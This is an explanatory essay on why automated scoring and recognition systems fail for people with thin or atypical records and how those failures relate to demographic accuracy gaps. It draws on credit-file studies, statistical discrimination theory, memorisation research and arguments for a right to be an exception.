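# Why automated systems misread some people, and how this overlaps with accuracy gaps between demographic groups

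## What it means for an automated system to read a person

Banks, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices use software to judge people. The software takes in a record, such as a loan file, a photograph or a list of prescriptions, and returns an output the institution can act on, such as a risk score, a matching name or a place in a queue. Reading a person, in this sense, means producing that output from the record. Some people are hard for a given system to read, meaning that it returns nothing about them or a less reliable output than it returns for most people. This can happen when they have left few records, have led unusual lives or have faces that the camera captures poorly.

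Researchers have also found that such systems can make more errors about some demographic groups than about others, including in tests of face recognition, pedestrian detection and diagnostic programs. Some of the people who are hard to read may be members of the groups with higher error rates. Researchers can show this only if they record both how thin or unusual each person's data are and which group the person belongs to, and many studies record only one of these.

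Long before computers, officials who governed from a distance had a similar difficulty, which the political scientist James C. Scott calls a problem of legibility. They cannot work with the names and measures that locals use, so they impose standard ones. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work well locally but could confuse an ambulance dispatcher, and state maps call the road Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. In the Florentine census of 1427, second names were less common where there were fewer officials. A third of households in the city declared one, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott adds that large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, because for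 them simplification has to be profitable.

### From a form to a decision

Suppose a childminder who has just moved house applies for a car loan on her phone. The first step in a typical application is capture. She types her name, address and income into a form, and the app photographs her face and her driving licence to check that they match. This step already loses some information about her, because the form has one box for an employer and three families pay her.

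Next the lender looks for information about her from other institutions, chiefly her file at a credit bureau, which collects records of borrowing and repayment. Where the records share no identifying number, the software has to link them by a "key" such as a name, address, phone number or email address. *Algorithmic Exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) describes how these keys fail. Poor households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, and clerks misspell names. Phone companies in the United States reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, and some people who received a recycled number have found their identity merged with a stranger's. A failed match at a credit bureau can leave a "fragment file", a piece of someone's credit history that was never linked to the main record (Kambara, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*).

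The software then converts the file into features, meaning the numbers that a model can use: months since the first account, late payments in the past two years, declared income. From these the model computes a score. Tucker writes the simplest version as

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the predicted outcome, here whether the childminder will repay, and X is her list of features. The weights, β, come from other people's histories, and ε covers whatever the features leave unexplained. Someone at the lender must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. An applicant above the threshold gets the loan in seconds, while one below it is refused or waits for an employee to look at the file. In other systems, the action is an alert to a social worker or a gate that stays shut.

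### Four ways for a reading to fail

If the linking step finds no file for the childminder, X is empty and the lender's system may return no score. Kambara, writing for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimated that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in December 2020 and that another 9.8% had a record but no score. These figures are not broken down by group. Missing outputs are more common in advertising. Tucker describes a test in which researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked fourteen data brokers, firms that compile and sell profiles of consumers, to predict each person's age and gender from the cookies in their browser. Ten of the brokers had a prediction for fewer than 1,500 people, and the broker with the widest coverage had one for 14,342.

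A person may have a file that holds very little data. If the childminder has one credit card, eight months old, her score rests on a handful of payments, and a single late one can change it sharply. A milder example is an online shopper with two purchases on record, one of them a present for a friend's baby, who gets weeks of adverts for pushchairs. In a more serious case, Tucker and a colleague, Anja Lambrecht, bought Google search adverts against 865 combinations of first and last names. The advertising system shows a new advert for a while to test whether it appeals to people, then decides whether to keep it. Names given mostly to Black Americans are rarer, so the system gathers data on them more slowly, and the adverts stayed up longer beside those names. Tucker counts this as a case of a system that cannot make a prediction, but it looks more like a poor output from too little data,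 and the missing data are about a name rather than a person.

A third failure affects people whose records contain plenty of data. The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) describes a woman who received a high score from NarxCare, a program that most American states' prescription databases use to estimate a patient's risk of addiction, apparently from the number of doctors, pharmacies and prescriptions in the record. Because of the score, a hospital took her off opioid painkillers and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient. She had no drug problem, but her record included prescriptions for her two sick dogs, which broke the assumption that a drug on a person's record is for that person. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference because the company keeps its formula secret. The same article reports that about 20% of the people flagged as "doctor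 shoppers" by similar risk factors in fact have cancer, and so see several specialists.

The sensor can also fail before any record exists, as when the childminder takes her photograph in a dim hallway and the app cannot match it to her licence. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) notes that expression, pose, resolution, distortion, noise and blur all affect how much information a face image holds. No later step can restore what the image lacks. Recognition also depends on the person. Specialists in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies, call users sheep if they are easy to recognise, goats if they are difficult to recognise, lambs if they are easy to imitate, and wolves if they are good at imitating others. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports twelve tests on a single database of iris images, with different code sizes, encoders and safety settings. A user's class depended on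 the settings as well as on the user, so the same person can be hard for one system to read and easy for another.

### Counting the errors

The table gives invented counts for a program that checks scans for a disease. Each group has 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A false negative is an ill person the program misses, and a false positive is a healthy person it flags.

| Version and group | False negatives, of 100 ill | False positives, of 900 healthy |
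|---|---|---|
| Older, group A | 10 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| Older, group B | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Newer, group A | 2 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Newer, group B | 4 (4%) | 18 (2%) |

With either version, the hospital could lower the threshold to miss fewer ill people, but it would flag more healthy ones. One error rate can therefore mislead if it is quoted without the other. A plain accuracy figure is worse. *Beyond Humans* (2026), a paper on recognising animal faces, gives an example in which 100 people state who they are, ten of them are lying, and the system accepts everybody. The system is right 90% of the time but lets in every impostor.

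The table also shows how people can honestly disagree about progress. Group B's miss rate is double group A's in both the older and newer versions, but the difference between them has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2. An ill person in group B has good reason to care more about the fall in their group's miss rate from 20% to 4%. An engineer who wants to know whether the cause of the disparity is gone should look at the ratio, which has not changed.

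Developers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of error rates. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. It describes the ranking across all possible thresholds, so a model with a high AUC can still make many errors at the one threshold in use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports an audit of a model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. Its AUC was 0.94. The threshold in use produces a suggested alert for the top 5% of scores, and these alerts covered 73% of the children whom the authorities did separate. Of every 1,000 children, 50 are therefore flagged, and about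 two of those 50 are separated. The officials who received the audit in 2020 never published it, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a model's predicted frequencies match the observed ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Poor calibration is sometimes deliberate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that a program in a Brazilian hospital predicted death rates of 31.2% among men and 26.2% among women, when the actual rates were 17.4% and 12.3%. Overpredicting deaths kept false negatives down to 5 or 6% but gave the staff more false alarms. The audit compared patients by sex and age and did not measure how little information each patient's record contained.

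### Missing predictions as a harm

All these measures cover only people for whom the system produced an output. An auditor who compares a lender's approval rates by race will overlook the applicants whom the system never scored. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, argues that the law should treat such exclusion as a class of harm equal in importance to bias. In her equation, work on bias has mostly been about β, the weights that a model takes from other people's histories, whereas exclusion comes from missing data in X, the information about the person being assessed. She compares this to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the map may be excellent but the device has lost the car's position.

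Her examples are mostly hypothetical. A credit model that requires five years of formal income will return nothing for a gig worker, and a résumé screener built around structured employment records will skip people with winding or undocumented careers. Besides people on low incomes, she names new immigrants, survivors of domestic violence who use aliases, and the digitally disconnected, but the proposal gives no counts for these three groups. The evidence on income is firmer. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests involving 15 data brokers and found that better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. They linked successful profiling to hours online and the number of devices a person owned, so the study covers both how little data there is about a person and that person's social position.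 Differences between the brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

Tucker's proposals to legislators are modest. Two US Senate bills, from 2023 and 2025, address biased outputs but not missing ones. She would add "exclusion" to the list of harms and have auditors check who lacks the data that a prediction needs. She does not recommend what should happen to those people next. She sometimes uses "exclusion" more loosely to mean any harm from insufficient data, including the allocation of Covid vaccines by a survey that undercounts some groups. The narrow sense, in which a system returns no output about a person because it has too little data, is more useful because auditors can count such cases.

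Statisticians' standard reply is to fill the gaps by imputation, which means estimating a missing value from similar people. Tucker answers that imputation needs some data to start from, and that many excluded people have no row in the dataset at all. She says that in practice many systems don't try to impute and return nothing. A rule against missing outputs might also tempt firms to guess. Tucker concedes this risk but says people can at least examine a bad output.

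The more serious objection is that some people are better off unread. Tucker herself points out that unusual naming practices and frequent moves saved many Roma and Sinti from the Nazis, so her later proposal applies only where a prediction makes the person better off, and it exempts anyone who deliberately avoids leaving data. The first condition is hard to apply because credit scoring, for example, helps some applicants and hurts others, and nobody knows which until the system has computed the score.

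### Hard-to-read people and groups with more errors

In the older version of the invented scanner, the program misses 20 of the 100 ill people in group B and 10 of the 100 in group A. It still finds most of the ill people in group B, so belonging to that group does not by itself make a patient hard to read, and belonging to group A does not guarantee that a patient will be read correctly. The miss rate also doesn't show how misses are distributed within a group. The program might miss the same 20 people in group B on every scan, in which case the group contains some very hard-to-read people. Or it might miss each of the 100 one time in five, in which case nobody in the group stands out and all of them fare somewhat worse than the members of group A. To tell which is true, a researcher needs repeated tests on the same people, or some measure of how sparse or unusual each person's data are.

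Group differences can arise even when people's records are complete and ordinary. Tucker gives the example of a hiring model that favours graduates of four-year colleges over those of community colleges. Such a model can give lower scores to applicants from poorer families.

A system can also misjudge people who belong to no recognised minority. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) imagines an electricity company that demands a large deposit from Alice because she drives a certain model of car, lives in a certain postcode area and was born between 1981 and 1987. Of the customers who fit that description, 5% will leave with an unpaid debt. The prediction may be well calibrated for the group without showing whether Alice will pay, as 95% of them do. Discrimination law has no category for drivers of that car, owners of sick dogs, or people without a middle name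 who have to fill in a form that requires one. On a larger scale, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that the developers of the Latin American child-welfare model left 16- and 17-year-olds out of both training and testing. The system still scores them every month, whatever their family's income or origin.

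## Theory: why sparse and unusual records lead to errors

The mathematics of thin records comes from labour economics. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) describes an employer who cannot observe an applicant's skill and must estimate it from an imperfect test score and the average skill of the applicant's race or sex. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) examines this model and reworks it under other assumptions. The model also applies outside hiring, for example to a lender who relies on whatever a credit file suggests about a person instead of a test score.

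### The best guess from a noisy record

Call the applicant's true quality q, and call the reading that the lender gets from the file the signal, y. The signal is the truth plus an error:

y = q + u

The error u averages zero and is unrelated to q, and both follow a bell curve. The lender's best estimate of q is then

estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Here m is the average quality in the applicant's group, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The weight w is the slope of the regression line that best predicts q from y, which equals the covariance of q and y divided by the variance of y. Because u is unrelated to q, the covariance is Var(q) and the variance of y is Var(q) + Var(u). So w is the share of the variance in signals that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. If w is 0.8 and a signal is 150 points above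 the group average, the best guess is that 120 of those points are real.

Suppose a lender's applicants have an average quality of 600, with a standard deviation of 100. A full file gives a signal whose error has a standard deviation of 50, so w = 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.80. For a thin file, the error's standard deviation is 110, so w = 10,000 / 22,100 = 0.45. The other results are calculated from the formula and the bell curve.

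| | Full file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a signal of 750 | 720 | 668 |
| Estimate from a signal of 450 | 480 | 532 |
| Applicants with an estimate above 700 | 13% | 7% |
| Applicants with an estimate above 500 | 87% | 93% |
| Chance that someone of true quality 750 gets an estimate above 700 | 69% | 26% |

If two applicants both have a signal of 750, a lender with a cut-off of 700 approves the one with the full file and refuses the one with the thin file. If both have a signal of 450 and the cut-off is 500, the thin file passes with an estimate of 532 and the full file fails with 480. A thin record therefore hurts applicants where approval is rare and helps them where it is common. The lender has not been careless. Each estimate is the best available, and 16% of applicants with either kind of file are truly above 700. But a good applicant would notice the last row of the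 table.

In the basic model, every worker is hired at a wage equal to their estimated skill, so two groups with the same average skill receive the same average pay. In the group whose skill is harder to measure, the most skilled workers are underpaid and the least skilled are overpaid, and these errors cancel out. Aigner and Cain were therefore reluctant to call the model a theory of discrimination. The errors no longer cancel out when there is a cut-off, because people below it get nothing. In their most extreme illustration, a test measures white workers' skill perfectly and Black workers' skill not at all, and the employer hires only people whose estimate is above average. Half the white workers and none of the Black workers get jobs, although the two groups are equally skilled. Aigner and Cain thought the version with a cut-off fitted college admissions better than most labour markets.

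A thin file also leaves the lender more uncertain. The variance remaining after the lender sees the signal is Var(q)(1 − w), which gives a standard deviation of 45 points for the full file and 74 for the thin one. A cautious lender might lower its estimates to allow for that uncertainty, and applicants with thin files would then lose on average as well as at the top. Aigner and Cain doubted that caution could explain much of the pay gap between Black and white Americans, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% for the same schooling. They argued that large firms can spread such risks, that less cautious employers should bid for the undervalued workers, and that a big enough penalty should create a market for better tests.

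When groups have different averages, the formula makes a person's group matter more the less a lender knows about that person. If one group averages 600 and another 560, the estimates for two applicants with the same signal, one from each group, differ by (1 − w) × 40. That is 8 points if both have full files and 22 if both have thin ones. Aigner and Cain did not regard this as economic discrimination if the averages are accurate, and they looked for the injustice earlier, for example in schooling. They added that paying people by expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy.

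These results assume that the lender knows how noisy each file is, which economists have since tried to measure for real credit scores. If the software instead applies the full-file weight of 0.80 to everybody, estimates for applicants with thin files swing too far in both directions, and 20% of these applicants clear the cut-off of 700 instead of 7%. An applicant with a thin file and a true quality of 650 has a 25% chance of approval instead of 6%. The lender also approves more good applicants, but loses money on more bad loans. Thin files can therefore lead mostly to wrongful refusals, or to both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, depending on how developers treat missing information.

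### Splitting an accuracy gap into noise, bias and variance

In the signal model, the lender knows the averages and the weights exactly. A real system has to learn them from data on a limited number of other people, which adds two more sources of error. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide the total error into noise, variance and bias. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the recorded features. Variance is the error that comes from which people happened to be in the training data, and it would change with a different sample. Bias, in this technical sense, is the gap between the best possible prediction and the typical prediction across many such samples. It arises when a model is too rigid, for instance when it fits a straight line to a curve.

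For each group the three add up to the expected error, so the accuracy gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance can reduce error, because where the typical model is wrong, an unstable one will sometimes be right by chance. Differences between groups can also cancel, so the accuracy gap can be zero even when one group has noisier records and the other has a worse-fitting model.

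More training examples reduce variance, and examples from the group with the higher variance narrow the accuracy gap most. A more flexible model reduces bias. Neither reduces noise, so developers who want to reduce it must measure something new about the people being judged. The childminder has one eight-month-old credit card, and a million more files from other borrowers would not reduce the 74 points of doubt that her thin file leaves. They might help someone with a full but atypical file, because they could include a few similar people.

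Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance often means making predictions worse for the group that was easier to predict, which is hard to defend in a hospital. New information can also increase variance. For example, a program might predict a patient's outcome from the most similar earlier patients. If the hospital adds every patient's weight in each year of life, noise falls because the description is finer, but variance may rise because fewer earlier patients match it.

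The researchers tested the method on American census data from 32,561 people, using a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. When the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, the difference in false negatives between women and men shrank by 40%, which points to variance as a cause. The researchers estimated that even with unlimited data, a difference of about 4 percentage points in false negatives would remain, along with a difference of 8 points in false positives, which were more common for men. Their noise estimates were also higher for men. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suspect that the available features explain men's salaries in those jobs better than women's. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer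 categories would help.

A second test used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. It was highest for a mixed category called "Other", which made up 14.8%. A small share of the training data is evidently not enough to make predictions about a group inaccurate. In both tests, the researchers recorded each person's group and looked for clusters with large accuracy gaps, such as cancer patients. They did not measure how much information each person's record held.

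### Why a model has to fit its oddest examples

An atypical record can be as complete as anyone's, but the training data contains few similar people. Engineers traditionally used regularisation, which penalises complicated models, to make models follow broad patterns rather than fit isolated examples. Yet the most accurate image and text classifiers fit nearly all of their training examples, including outliers and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019) offers an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*.

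Suppose a program learns to flag addiction from 50,000 prescription files, and exactly one file belongs to a healthy person who collects drugs for a sick dog. Everything else in the data suggests that a file like this means addiction. The program can label it correctly only by memorising it. Feldman defines memorisation as the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(right on this example, if trained with it) − P(right on this example, if trained without it)

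Whether memorising the file is worthwhile depends on how many such people there are. If about one patient in 50,000 collects drugs for a dog, memorising this file will probably help the program read future patients like its owner correctly. If the true rate is one in five million, memorising it gains almost nothing. The program cannot tell which is the case from a single example. *SoK* (2023), a review, points out that a mislabelled file looks no different either. The program therefore does best to memorise all of its one-off examples, including the useless ones, because otherwise it would lose the useful ones. However, memorising a mislabelled file can do harm when many similar files already show the right answer.

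Feldman turns this into a lower bound. The expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the model fails to fit)

where τ is the expected frequency of a pattern that has appeared exactly once. His numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common pattern is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 patterns and 50,000 training examples, each one-off that the model ignores costs about 0.47/50,000 in accuracy. That sounds negligible, but about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A model that ignored them would add roughly 7 percentage points to an error rate that could have been about 15%.

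Regularisation limits memorisation, and compressing a model can too. Differential privacy limits it by design, because it is a way of training so that no one person's record can change the result by much. These limits reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman analyses three populations under the same limit, where training on an example can raise the model's chance of getting that example right by at most 50 percentage points.

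| Population | Patterns | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well sampled | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Thinly sampled | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the table's first two populations are groups in one dataset, smoothing reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. For a group as large as the first but with five times as many ways of living, it reduces accuracy about twice as much as for the first. Most of the gap between the first two groups, 9.5 percentage points, exists before any smoothing. The training data contain no examples of many of the smaller group's patterns, so memorisation cannot help with them.

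Feldman cites experiments that fit this account. In one, ordinary training reached 92.8% accuracy on photographed house numbers, while a privacy-protecting method reached 82.7%. In other work, such methods reduced accuracy most for atypical examples and less well represented groups. But memorisation can compromise privacy by letting an outsider discover that a particular person's record was in the training data. The people most exposed are those whose unusual records would most improve accuracy for others like them.

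Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image collections by estimating how much each training example affected the model's accuracy on each test example. In Feldman's summary of that work, removing the memorised examples lowered accuracy markedly, and many of them visibly resembled unusual test images, as the theory predicts. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts those results as further support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps because a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases. According to the survey, though, it is unclear how far some of the formal results apply to more typical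 datasets. Images and text also differ greatly from records about people, such as loan files, so applying the theory to those records remains a plausible extrapolation.

### A right to be an exception

If some people are bound to fall outside any rule, an institution that uses one may have a duty to them. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that nobody may presume a data-driven rule fits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. They argue that before harming someone based on such a rule, a decision-maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, with more care required for greater harm.

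The argument starts from the fact that many different rules could do the same job. A slight change in the training data, or a change in the goal that the developers set, may make a different set of people the exceptions. Nobody can list these people in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule. They are exceptions through no fault of their own, and a high average accuracy is little help in judging whether any one applicant is among them. So the decision-maker, who chose the rule, should have to show that it suits the case.

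Cen and Raghavan argue that exceptions include more than the people whom the training data underrepresent. If underrepresentation were the only cause, exceptions would be fairly easy to predict. A model can also be wrong about someone because it is too simple, which is bias in the sense above. It may lack relevant facts, as when a computer science department selects graduate students by undergraduate subject and grades and turns away people with good work experience. Or it may have learned from a different population, such as American criminal cases when the defendant is British. Chen and colleagues' decomposition has no term for this last problem, because it assumes that the people judged come from the same population as the training data.

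*The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, explains why more detail about a person cannot remove all the uncertainty. However closely a parole applicant resembles earlier prisoners who reoffended, the score is still based on what other people did. A judge must therefore weigh the remaining uncertainty against the harm of another year in prison. The signal model illustrates why the person deciding needs to know about that uncertainty. An estimate of 620 from a full file leaves about a 4% chance that the applicant's true quality is above 700, compared with 14% for the same estimate from a thin file. A lender who sees only "620" cannot tell these applicants apart, and so has no reason to look again at one of them or to decline to decide.

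One objection is that every rule has exceptions, including the ones people use. A bank manager with a rule of thumb also judges people by earlier customers, and Cen agrees that human judgment rests on past cases. Cen and Raghavan give three reasons for treating software differently, some stronger than others. The first is that developers train and test models on averages, but Cen and Raghavan concede that people also rely on averages, so this reason does little to distinguish software from human judgment.

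Their point about scale is much stronger. Suppose that each of three lenders wrongly refuses one good applicant in five. If the lenders judge independently, all three refuse fewer than 1% of good applicants. If they all use the same model and it reads the same file in the same way, all three refuse 20%. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, every lender refuses the same people. How much this matters depends on how many institutions share a model or its data. Human judges can also make the same errors as one another, and a prejudice that most employers hold does the same damage without any software.

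The third reason is opacity. Small changes in the training data or the input can reverse a model's answer, and the person affected may never learn why. Many models have this problem, but a short scorecard is easier to inspect than a judge's reasoning. Cen herself cites research in which judges' leniency depended on when they heard a case, and a study of pretrial decisions in which an algorithm would have been more accurate and less racially biased than judges. So handing every doubtful case back to a person doesn't guarantee a better reading.

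The duty that remains after this reply depends more on the stakes than on the machine. American law already recognises a similar duty for rules that people wrote. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character, record and circumstances. *Outliers Exist*, a later abstract, also describes a duty on decision-makers to weigh harm, uncertainty and how well the rule fits the individual, with none of the three automatically prevailing. When one model serves a whole market, its scale is a reason to take the duty more seriously.

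The duty is easiest to apply where one outcome is plainly the harmful one, as in sentencing. It is harder to apply to a doctor, who can hurt a patient by treating or by not treating, or to an employer with one vacancy, who can make an exception for one applicant only by refusing another. Cen allows for this by letting a decision-maker defend a rule by arguing that changing it would cost too much or disproportionately harm other people. A claimant could answer by proposing a better procedure. This legal test is workable, but an applicant with a thin file who wants a modest loan is unlikely to bring the case.

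### What the equations leave open

None of these theories establishes which groups have thinner or rarer records, and the signal model's results depend on what is assumed about each group. Phelps assumed that true skill varied more among Black workers and that the test was equally noisy for everyone, which makes the test a better guide for Black workers and favours them at high scores. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing. They saw no reason to assume a difference in the spread of ability, and they cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones. They therefore reached the opposite result from the same formula.

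Feldman's rare patterns depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data, so they need not match any category a person would recognise, such as race or sex. Cen writes that the exceptions algorithms miss "do not fall neatly along demographic lines", which may well be right, but she gives no count.

In the example of the lender with a cut-off of 700, if 20% of group A and 40% of group B have thin files and everything else is equal, the lender approves about 12% of group A and 11% of group B. This accuracy gap is too small for many audits to detect, even though thin files are twice as common in group B. If group A is nine-tenths of the population, it also contains 82% of the people with thin files. With other shares, or a larger difference in noise, the gap could be wide and most of the hard-to-read people could belong to group B. Researchers can find out which case is closer to the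 truth only by counting real files in each group.

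## Studies of credit files and health records

Credit bureaus hold files on nearly all American adults, so researchers can count the thin files in each group. They can also compare each person's score with what that person later repaid. Medical records also cover most people, but they are scattered among hospitals and insurers, and studies that use them are harder to interpret.

### Adults without a usable credit file

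A 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit record in December 2010. This remained the standard estimate for ten years, until Kambara corrected it to 13.5 million in June 2025.

The CFPB estimates how many adults have no credit record by subtracting the number of credit records from the number of adults in the census. The sample of records behind its 2015 report omitted everyone whose record held only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts sent to collection, so the CFPB counted these people as having no record. It also made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction by counting people as having a record when the only entry was a lender's inquiry, which shows no history of borrowing. Correcting only the smaller mistake would have raised the share of adults without a record from 11% to 12%.

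| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with too little information to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the next two. It lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.4%. A lender who requests a score for someone in any of these three rows gets none. By 2020, 7 million adults had no record and about 25 million had one that the CFPB's chosen model could not score. Other scoring models have different rules and might score some of those 25 million.

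Kambara leaves a breakdown by group to later work. In the 2015 report, about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no record, compared with 9% of white adults. Those figures come from the incomplete sample, and correcting it may have changed the differences between groups as well as the total.

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked a credit bureau's files to census forms and tax returns for more than 25 million people. They used the race people had reported to the census and their parents' income from tax data. The researchers and the bureau agreed in advance on a list of Social Security numbers, so anyone on the list without a match has no file at that bureau. About 91% of people had a file by age 30.

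An earlier version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), reports the share of people who had a credit score at age 35. It was 96% for white, 95% for Asian, 93% for Black and Hispanic, and 89% for American Indian and Alaska Native people. It was 98% for people whose parents were in the top fifth of incomes and 91% for those whose parents were in the bottom fifth. The researchers call these differences modest, which is fair in percentage points. But having no score was more than four times as common among people from the poorest families (9%) as among those from the richest (2%). Among Black people, 7% had no score, compared with 4% of white people.

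Young Black and white adults also have similar numbers of accounts in their credit files. At age 30, Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts and white Americans had 11. The averages diverge after that age, more by parental income than by race. So among young adults, thin files are not heavily concentrated in one racial group.

### Less accurate scores for some mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how much thin files affect accuracy. They merged the credit bureau TransUnion's files on 50 million consumers with property deeds, information on lenders, and marketing data about the same people. The study covers both the contents of each person's file and the person's demographic group, so it can show whether the two overlap. The group labels are estimates, however. Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined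 low income as the bottom quarter of the sample on the bureau's income estimate.

Nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage they never received. Studying only approved applicants would distort the results, because lenders picked them for looking safe. But 91% of the rejected applicants had some other credit product, so Blattner and Nelson counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the two years after applying.

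They checked this substitute on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Of those who defaulted on other debts, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of those who didn't. The link is clear, but about two thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had not defaulted on other debts. The substitute measures general trouble with debt better than it measures mortgage risk. It is still a reasonable test of a credit score, which is meant to predict roughly that general trouble.

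The score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others. Its AUC was 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower than the 0.868 for those with higher incomes. These percentages understate the loss because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's advantage over guessing was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

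A scoring model might cause this in two ways. The same entry in a file might mean different things in different groups, and the law forbids lenders from building a separate model for each group. Or a model might fit the majority best because more of its training data comes from them. Blattner and Nelson tested both ideas by building their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 items from each file. The table shows the AUC for the commercial score and for their best model, built with XGBoost, a machine-learning method.

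| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, both groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Separate models and equal weights made almost no difference, and the results by income were similar. The separate models also relied on much the same entries, which suggests a late payment means about the same thing in every group. When the researchers cut the majority's training data to the size of the minority's, accuracy for the majority barely fell. This leaves what Chen and colleagues call noise as the likely cause, meaning that the files contain less information about what some applicants will do.

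Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology cannot fix the disparity, and their results support this. Still, their model ranked minority applicants more accurately (0.840) than the commercial score ranked everyone else (0.829). The comparison favors the new model because the researchers trained it on exactly this outcome and this kind of applicant. But a minority applicant who wants an accurate score could benefit from a better model even if the gap between groups stays the same.

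### Thin files or past defaults

The score ranked applicants less accurately when they had few accounts. Its AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. To see how much such differences matter, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over a lifetime or less than ten years of history. The table shows four of the nine types. A serious default is a payment at least 90 days late.

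| Type of file | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Share of non-minority applicants | Share of minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no past default | 0.827 | 0.752 | 15% | 14% |
| Thin, serious past default | 0.688 | 0.665 | 11% | 24% |
| Thick with a mortgage, no past default | 0.820 | 0.792 | 25% | 11% |
| Thick with a mortgage, serious past default | 0.756 | 0.738 | 10% | 12% |

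Differences in the mix of files account for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap by income. The researchers give thin files as their main example of the problem, but past defaults seem to matter more for minority applicants in the table. Thin files without a default were equally common in both groups, and nearly all the extra thin files among minority applicants already contained a serious default. For non-minority applicants without a default, the score worked as well on thin files as on thick ones with a mortgage.

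By a rough calculation from the published shares, past defaults account for at least 70% of the effect of file mix in the comparison by minority status. The rest comes from thin files and from having no mortgage. Thin files matter more for people on low incomes. A quarter of them had a thin file with no default, compared with 15% of applicants with higher incomes. In the comparison by income, thin files and the lack of a mortgage together explain perhaps 30 to 45% of the mix effect.

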